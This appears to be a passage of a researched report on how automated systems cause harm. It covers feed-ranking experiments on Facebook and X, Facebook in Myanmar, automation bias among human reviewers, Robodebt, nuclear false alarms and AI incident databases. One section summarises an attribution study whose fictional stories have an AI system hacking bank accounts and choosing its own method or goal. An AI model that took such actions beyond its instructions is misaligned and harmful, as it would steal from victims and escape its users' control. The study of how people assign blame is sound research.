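*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence that tiny effects can add up. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a banner that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 users saw the banner without their friends' pictures, and 613,000 saw no banner.

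The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher, or about one extra voter for every 256 people, among those who saw the banner with faces than among those who saw no banner. The banner without faces had no measurable effect.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the banner brought out about 60,000 voters directly. This is roughly the effect per person multiplied by the 6.3 million matched users, then divided by 0.4 because the available records covered about 40% of registered voters. They estimate that it also brought out another 280,000 voters among close friends of the people who saw it. The total of 340,000 is about 0.14% of the voting-age population.

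The standard error of the effect was 0.17 points, so the direct total could plausibly be anywhere from about 9,000 to 114,000. The method assumes that the banner had no effect on users whom the researchers couldn't match. If the banner affected all 60 million recipients equally, the direct total would be about 234,000.

A replication during the 2012 presidential election gives the finding some support. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) estimate that a similar banner, together with stories in the feed about friends who had voted, raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. They estimate 270,000 extra votes in total, two-thirds of them from close friends of people who saw the messages. The direct effect was statistically significant only when they controlled for whether people had voted in 2010.

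An effect of this size could swing a close election if it mostly reached one party's supporters. Bond and colleagues note that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But the 2010 banner went to supporters of both parties, so many of the extra votes presumably cancelled out.

In this experiment, Facebook put one fixed message at the top of the page for almost everyone and did not vary how the ranker ordered the posts underneath. The experiment shows that a simple system with enormous reach can change what people do offline, but it did not test whether the order of a feed can do so.

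Experiments can easily miss effects as small as the banner's, even when those effects matter. If 5,000 people were split evenly between two feeds and about half of them voted, the margin of error on the difference in turnout would be about 2.8 points, about seven times the banner's effect of 0.39 points. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take roughly 250,000 people in each group. The main ranking experiments have had between about 800 and 25,000 participants, so their null results rule out large effects on each person but not small ones that add up across many people.

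### Turning the algorithm off in 2020

Before 2023, debate about ranking often centred on the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. If ranking by engagement was dividing people, going back to chronological order might reduce that division.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run during the 2020 US election with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. More than 20,000 consenting users on each platform took part. For three months, some had a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual one.

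The group given chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues, or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

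Two related experiments also found no significant effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, involved 23,377 users and reduced what they saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This reduction had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims.

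Iyer lists several of the researchers' explanations. Three months may be too short, politics and news are a small part of what people see on Facebook, and opinions are hard to change during a heated campaign. The chronological group's friends also still had ranked feeds, which could influence what those friends shared. The changes may also have offset one another, since the chronological feed had more untrustworthy content but less incivility.

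Meta also complicated the comparison by making 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the control group's feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a separate Meta dataset that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time.

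Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the 24% drop had applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and their periods only partly overlap. The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, and does not show that their attitudes would have changed under the ordinary algorithm.

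Bagchi and colleagues' estimate also suggests how much a company can change what users see by adjusting a ranker. If the estimate is right, Meta cut the share of untrustworthy news views by nearly a quarter in a short time, without giving the ranker more discretion. The public still does not know when Meta made most of the 63 changes or exactly what each one did.

### What X's ranker promotes

Milli and colleagues studied what a ranking algorithm selects before asking whether it changes users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets each would have seen in the ranked feed, plus the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which feed each came from.

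The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

Users rated the political tweets in the ranked feed as less valuable than those in the chronological feed, although they slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets each user said they valued most. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but largely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents.

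These ratings capture reactions to individual tweets, which may fade within minutes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues looked for a change that would last after people stopped reading. In the summer of 2024 they had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four.

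After a three-day baseline, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds for a week and added more of them to other people's. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. People who saw fewer of these posts became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using X, but the survey afterwards showed no measurable change in either.

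The effects are more believable because they ran in opposite directions and were nearly equal in size. But the estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group. Piccardi and colleagues measured the effects the day after the experiment, so it is unclear how long they lasted. They compare the effect to about three years of rising hostility between American parties, which makes a shift of two degrees on a 100-degree scale sound larger than it is.

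### Turning X's algorithm on

While the extension tested rankings that researchers had designed, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the one X was using in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

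The table shows each group's difference, in percentage points, from similar users who stayed on their original feed:

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
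| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically significant. On an overall index of political views, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Turning it off barely changed the other group's average, which should have moved about as far in the opposite direction if turning it off undid the effect. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

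Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who turned it on began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off would not remove its influence.

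The explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and because the algorithm was the default, they had usually chosen it deliberately. They may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The comparison for turning the algorithm on also involved only about 1,200 people, and Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the effect.

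It is also unclear why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. X may have chosen weights that helped those posts, or the posts may have drawn more of the reactions that its ranker rewarded. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier study found a similar tilt on Twitter in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. A ranker that predicts engagement could therefore favour one side without anyone designing it to.

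### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension that could alter their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at once. A control group kept their normal feeds, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. A third inserted stories from 95 news outlets. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or were likely to appeal to both sides.

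Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. They narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy for opponents or knowledge of the news, even though one of the alternatives added news.

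Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and only three of them changed significantly. If none of the alternatives had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% probability that at least one outcome would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The polarization finding is more credible than that suggests, because all five alternatives had estimates in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. But the effect is very small for six months of altered feeds.

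With the alternatives, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and about 20 seconds more a day on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the alternatives that added news or challenged stereotypes. X, at least, might be able to make its feed less divisive without reducing the time people spend on it.

### Why null and positive results can both be right

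Guess and colleagues found no change in the views of people on Meta's platforms within three months of leaving a ranked feed they were used to. Gauthier and colleagues found no such change on X either. They did find a change among people who started using X's algorithm, but this does not contradict the Meta result, which is about people who stopped using one.

Changing to chronological order is also a crude intervention because it alters the mix of politics, news and entertainment at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. It may therefore be a poor test of the effects of hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues instead moved only the posts they expected to be most divisive.

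Platforms also differ in how much political content they show. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the posts people saw during the baseline were political, although the researchers had excluded anyone who saw very little politics. Political news was a much smaller part of the Facebook feed in 2020, so a new ranking had less political material to rearrange.

Results also depend on which outcomes a study measures. X's algorithm changed opinions on current events but not how people felt about the two parties. This makes sense, because many Americans have felt strongly about the parties for years, whereas a criminal investigation or a foreign leader may be new to them.

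The experiments are good evidence that a chronological feed would not quickly make people less polarized, and that ranking can shift some political attitudes, usually by a little. In percentage points, the effect of turning on X's algorithm was more than ten times the banner's effect on turnout, but the X effect was on survey answers, which are easier to change than whether someone votes.

### What experiments on individual users miss

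An experiment compares two groups, so it cannot detect anything that affects both equally. Suppose politicians learn that a ranker rewards anger and start writing angrier posts. This makes everyone 5 degrees colder toward the other party, and reading the ranked feed makes people another 2 degrees colder. An experiment that moved some users to a chronological feed would find a difference of 2 degrees, although the ranker caused a change of 7.

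Milli and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing their results. If users have learned to write what the ranker promotes, the chronological feed also contains more of it. People may also follow accounts because the ranker once showed them those accounts, as happened on X. The ranker therefore partly shapes the baseline that researchers use to measure its effects.

News publishers, for example, depend on rankers for part of their audience. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a drop in news visibility to Facebook's changes to its own algorithm. A publisher that loses readers this way might cut staff or cover different subjects, which would affect people who never use Facebook. Experiments that assign individual readers to different feeds can't measure these effects.

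Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a platform applied them to everyone. Less hostile users might share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might adapt to the new incentives. The experiment also left out phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These are good reasons to expect a larger effect, but nobody has tested it, and some politicians might instead find new ways to attract attention with hostile posts.

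*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving all users of a platform a chronological feed at once. Engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but it rises in about a third of the months, so an experiment in a single month might get the direction of the average effect wrong. In the simulation, people with a chronological feed can see only accounts they have already retweeted, so the model cannot capture the discovery of new accounts that seems to have mattered on X.

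These ranking experiments also don't measure the effects of long exposure. The longest lasted six months, while many people have used ranked feeds for a decade or more. Some researchers have paid people to leave a platform. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook reduced polarization in a 2018 experiment. In a larger experiment in 2020, the estimated effect was a fall in net votes for Trump, but it did not meet the threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform removes friends, groups and advertising along with the ranking, so these experiments cannot separate the ranker's effect from that of the platform as a whole.

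### Facebook in Myanmar

The same difficulty arises in the most serious case against a social network, which concerns Facebook and the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Anti-Rohingya propaganda had been circulating on Facebook for years when Myanmar's army began a campaign of mass killing and arson against the Rohingya in August 2017. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. It did not determine how much violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent investigation of that question. Facebook had not given it figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

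Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which also found in 2018 that people had used the platform to incite violence. The company accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. Neither inquiry compared what people saw in their ranked feeds with what they would have seen in chronological order.

There is strong evidence that Facebook hosted these people, giving them accounts and an audience. In August 2018 the company removed 52 pages and 18 accounts linked to the army and other groups or individuals in Myanmar, and said that almost 12 million people followed them. In 2024 the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar reported that the army had secretly run a network of seemingly unrelated pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya.

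There is also good evidence that moderation failed. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in 2015 could speak Burmese. So although Myanmar had millions of users, almost nobody at the company could read a complaint about a Burmese post and judge whether to remove it.

The case against ranking is more indirect. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya. It relied partly on leaked company documents. One showed that more than 70% of the views of a video featuring Wirathu, a Buddhist monk known for anti-Muslim speeches, came from people to whom Facebook had suggested it after they watched another video. This is direct evidence of amplification, but it concerns one video in 2020, three years after the army's campaign began.

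A chronological feed would also have shown the army's posts to the people who followed its pages. Propaganda could have spread widely without a ranker, because the audience numbered in the millions and there were hardly any moderators. Only Facebook would have the records needed to measure how much the ranker added, by comparing how many people saw these posts in 2016 and 2017 with how many would have seen them in chronological order.

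The evidence therefore shows that Facebook's platform helped people who were inciting atrocities, and that the company failed to stop them. Ranking probably made matters worse, since ranking algorithms elsewhere have favoured angry and hostile posts, but nobody has shown by how much. The American experiments can't be used to estimate this effect, because they measured attitudes in a country with many other sources of news, and because a small increase in hostility towards a group could have far worse consequences where an army is preparing to attack that group.

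## Studies and inquiries on people who review a system's output

Nobody approves the order of a Facebook feed before a user sees it, but many other systems only give advice, and an official, a doctor or an officer has to agree before anything happens. These reviewers can limit a system's efficacy by rejecting bad recommendations before they do harm. If reviewers nearly always agree, though, the system has almost as much effect as it would acting alone.

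### How often people accept wrong advice

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). FirstEnergy's operators may have made an error of omission when their alarms failed. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting automated advice that deserves to be trusted.

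Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove in ordinary work, because often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. An experiment can avoid this problem by using a task with a known answer.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In the five easier rounds, participants could see everything they needed to check the advice.

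When the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

These percentages probably understate how persuasive the advice was, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong, leaving no correct answer to overturn. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

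The same problem affects the paper's finding on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds with AI advice. The advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so for that figure to be right, people would have had to reject correct advice about nine times out of ten. It is much more likely that many of them already had the right answer and kept it.

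The public's practice score is also striking because the task had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. People who can't do a task themselves will find it hard to correct a machine that does it. But practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other differences.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better performance, but they cannot prove it, because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so the result shows only that the cadets paid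 attention to the description.

Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

Professionals may do better than members of the public on tasks they know. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether an offender would reoffend, and often no knowledge of them. Studies of experts doing something close to their normal work found much weaker bias or none, but professionals who know that researchers are watching may take more care than usual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis, and notes that the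 size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

A more accurate system can also make its reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Half of the advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, so a reviewer who sees one mistake a month might catch a smaller share of the mistakes than the participants did.

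Review reduces total errors only if the reviewer rejects more wrong recommendations than correct ones. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 500 of 10,000 cases and a reviewer accepts 18% of it, letting 90 errors through. If the reviewer also rejects 1% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, that adds 95 errors, for a total of 185 instead of 500. If the reviewer rejects 5% of them, the total rises to 565, which is 65 more than with no reviewer.

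### Why attention may follow autonomy

People are unlikely to review a system carefully unless they think it could cause harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* suggests that whether they think so may depend on how much the system decides for itself.

In one of its experiments, about 160 British and American participants each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. In the first story, the user told it to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only asked it to make money, and the system chose the method. In the third, it chose the goal as well. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the system and the user had each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame:

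| What the AI system chose | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The method and the goal | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The system did the same thing in every story, but participants held it much more responsible when it chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. Participants who read the first story also judged how likely the losses would have been without the system and without the user, and gave similar answers for both. They apparently recognised that the system mattered, but still saw the user as the main cause.

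Another experiment added a developer who had either ignored the results of security tests or failed to run any. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

If people see a system without discretion as somebody's instrument, they may blame its users and never ask whether the system itself is dangerous. That would help explain why public debate about AI risk concentrates on agents. But the experiments measured blame in short fictional stories and did not test how closely people would monitor a system. The first story also gave people a good reason to blame the user, who had ordered a crime, whereas nobody ordered Knight's router to buy billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

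### Robodebt

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme did enormous harm with a calculation that a school pupil could do. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process:

1. It took a person's annual income from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
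3. It compared the average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that the reported figure was right.
5. If the person did not, the agency demanded repayment.

Suppose a casual worker stays with one employer all year but gets shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights, earning $1,000 in each. In the other 13, she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight and correctly reports that she earned nothing. Her annual income is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones). Using the average, the scheme calculates that she was overpaid $175 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her $2,275, although she owes nothing.

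Income averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed government data for the Robodebt inquiry and found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

The inquiry was a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public investigation. It concluded that the scheme often produced inaccurate results and did not calculate income as the law required. The automated system had no discretion and did not learn. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of it as an "extremely rigid" set of business rules.

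Sources differ on how many people Robodebt affected. Mortgage Business's *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports 1.73 billion Australian dollars of unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about $4,300 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, refers to more than 500,000 victims. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

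#### The checks that failed

Officials had averaged incomes before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Compliance officers had also been involved. According to passages of the royal commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the new scheme was meant to reduce, and preferably eliminate, the role of staff. The predicted savings depended on this.

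The people who received the letters became responsible for catching errors. They might need payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year to prove they had been paid unevenly. Someone who had lost the payslips, or who did not reply, got a debt by default.

Putting an officer back at the end of the process might not have solved the problem, because an officer who had to apply the same averaging rule would have approved the same false debts. The officer would also have needed a way to find out what the person earned in each fortnight, and permission to drop the case if nobody could find out.

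More senior reviewers could have stopped the scheme, but they had poor information. Legal advice from 2014 had warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. After heavy public criticism, the government paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. It continued until after the government's second most senior law officer advised in September 2019 that parts of it were not lawful.

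The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were helping to prepare the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated. Blaming officials makes sense here, because only people could have misled anyone about whether the arithmetic was legal. But automation let the scheme apply one mistake to hundreds of thousands of people.

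In the loss model's terms, Robodebt was slow and each wrong action was fairly small, but it took more than four years to stop, whereas Knight's router ran for 45 minutes.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that people have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and that departments publish the rules behind those decisions so that independent experts can check them. It also recommended that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

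### False alarms about nuclear attack

Robodebt's output took effect unless someone disproved it. By contrast, the American missile-warning system's displays could not launch anything, so people had to decide how to respond.

Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and radars then tracked the missiles. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts: two for the country's military leaders and one for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Some sensors also sent data directly to all four posts, so officers could compare NORAD's results with that data.

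On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had accidentally fed test data into the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that bomber crews went to their aircraft and at least ten fighters took off. Within about six minutes, officers had established that the satellites did not confirm an attack.

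The best-documented alarm came the following June. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the early hours of 3 June:

| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows two missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
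| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
| 2:49 | The officer raises it to a level that brings in senior commanders |
| 2:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally confirms that there is no attack |
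| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

The fault was in a computer chip that cost less than 50 cents. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) give three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the warning was false. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things.

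The officers were also used to false alarms. In the 18 months to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless events, almost seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats. This experience probably made them sceptical of the displays. But Hart and Goldwater worried that officers busy with stray data might respond too slowly to a real attack.

Even so, the officers did not handle the alarm especially well. They kept responding to it for half an hour after NORAD first reported that nothing was coming, and referred it to senior commanders when they already believed the data were wrong. On 6 June, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews back to their bombers. SAC then kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the command posts had agreed there was no attack.

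In the most famous false alarm, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the satellites' command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

#### How close to war?

Officials and auditors disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. According to TIME, the Secretary of Defense assured President Carter that there was no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data. The auditors, however, concluded in their 1981 report that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and GAO said in later testimony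 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The recorded actions support the senators' view more than the auditors'. Crews started engines and a few aircraft took off, but these were precautions that commanders could reverse. As of October 1980, nobody had called the highest level of conference, which would have included the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that leaders "decided against retaliation" in 1979. That wording probably makes retaliation sound closer than it was. A false alarm during a serious international crisis might have been much more dangerous, because officers would have had a reason to expect an attack.

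Some popular details are also uncertain. In one well-known story, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former Secretary of Defense, who heard it from Brzezinski. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* links it to 3 June 1980, when the alarm began shortly before three.

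Petrov became known as "the man who saved the world", according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. His decision was brave and correct, but that description is accurate only if the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles on a satellite warning alone. Its forces were mainly prepared to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The alarm also went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it before anyone acted. The story comes largely from Petrov's own account, with nothing as detailed as the American documents to check it against.

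Human judgement therefore worked in all four alarms, but four successes do not prove that it is reliable. If reviewers had a 50% chance of making a disastrous mistake each time, they would still get through four alarms safely one time in 16. The sample may also be biased towards successes, because a failure might have left nobody to hold an inquiry.

### What effective review requires

Giving reviewers enough time is the condition that most directly limits what a system can do. A person who needs 30 seconds to judge an action can check 120 an hour. The hypothetical trading tool in the loss model takes 60,000 actions an hour, so checking them all would take 500 people. An owner who wants real review has to slow the system down or pay for staff, so it is tempting to remove the reviewers, as Robodebt's designers did.

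Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample. This works particularly well for fixed rules, because they repeat the same mistake. If a quarter of Robodebt's demands had been false, an auditor who compared 20 randomly chosen demands with the people's payslips would have had a 99.7% chance of finding at least one false demand. An agent that makes a different mistake each time is harder to check this way, because a sample may miss the mistake that matters.

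Reviewers also need information that does not come from the system they are reviewing. In June 1980, the officers had direct data from satellites and radars. The 737 MAX pilots had to interpret several alarms set off by the same faulty sensor that was giving MCAS false readings. The Ombudsman had months to investigate Robodebt, but relied on officials who had something to hide.

Standing instructions can limit a reviewer's authority to refuse. SAC's duty officer could presumably see that NORAD's data conflicted with the direct feed, but had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. A person who must follow such a rule adds little judgement to the process. After the June alarms, SAC told its officers to compare the two sources first under most conditions. NORAD also installed a screen that showed its staff what they were sending to the other posts, which they previously had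 no way of knowing.

It also matters what happens if the reviewer does nothing. In Baum and Laux's terms, a person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. Robodebt issued debts if nobody intervened, whereas no American missiles were launched when officers hesitated over a warning. Requiring approval is safer if reviewers are slow, confused or absent, at least where inaction does little harm. But a reviewer can still approve something without understanding it, as Citigroup's trader did by clicking "OK".

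## Incident databases and road crashes compared by level of autonomy

AI incident databases collect thousands of brief accounts, mostly from news reports, whereas accident investigators and experimenters examine a few systems closely. Even if each account recorded how autonomous the system was, it would be hard to tell from the counts which kind does more harm, because the databases leave out many weakly autonomous systems and the counts are hard to interpret even for the systems they include. Road crashes allow a better comparison, because regulators require companies to report them and researchers sometimes know how far the vehicles drove.

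### Which failures become incidents

Three public databases supply most of the evidence. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors check stories that volunteers submit, and 9,218 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. The third database, AIAAIC, also covers controversies about algorithms and automation.

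*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident databases define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD requires actual harm and lists hazards separately. AIAAIC's definition refers to a sudden event that becomes public, which poorly fits a feed ranker that slowly changes what millions of people read.

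A harm enters an incident database only if someone notices it, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and the people running the database then find the report and judge it to be in scope. Differences at these six steps compound. If 90% of cases of one kind of harm passed each step, 53% would enter the database, compared with fewer than 2% for a kind of harm with a 50% pass rate at each step. Mengesha and colleagues expect a fatal driverless-car collision to be recorded, but not the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country.

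Researchers who combine the databases may remove still more simple systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, about two-thirds of them from the OECD's monitor. Its instructions for screening the monitor's news events exclude "generic IT failures" unless the summary identifies AI as part of how the system works. Knight's router, the AWS Enactors, the CrowdStrike update and the protective devices on the Iberian grid would probably all fail this test. The rule makes sense for a study of AI, but it removes systems that have very little discretion and enormous reach.

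The AI Incident Database includes some weakly autonomous systems, with entries for the 737 MAX crashes, the 2010 Flash Crash and Robodebt. These are famous cases, however, and a less famous failure of a fixed rule is much less likely to be called an AI incident.

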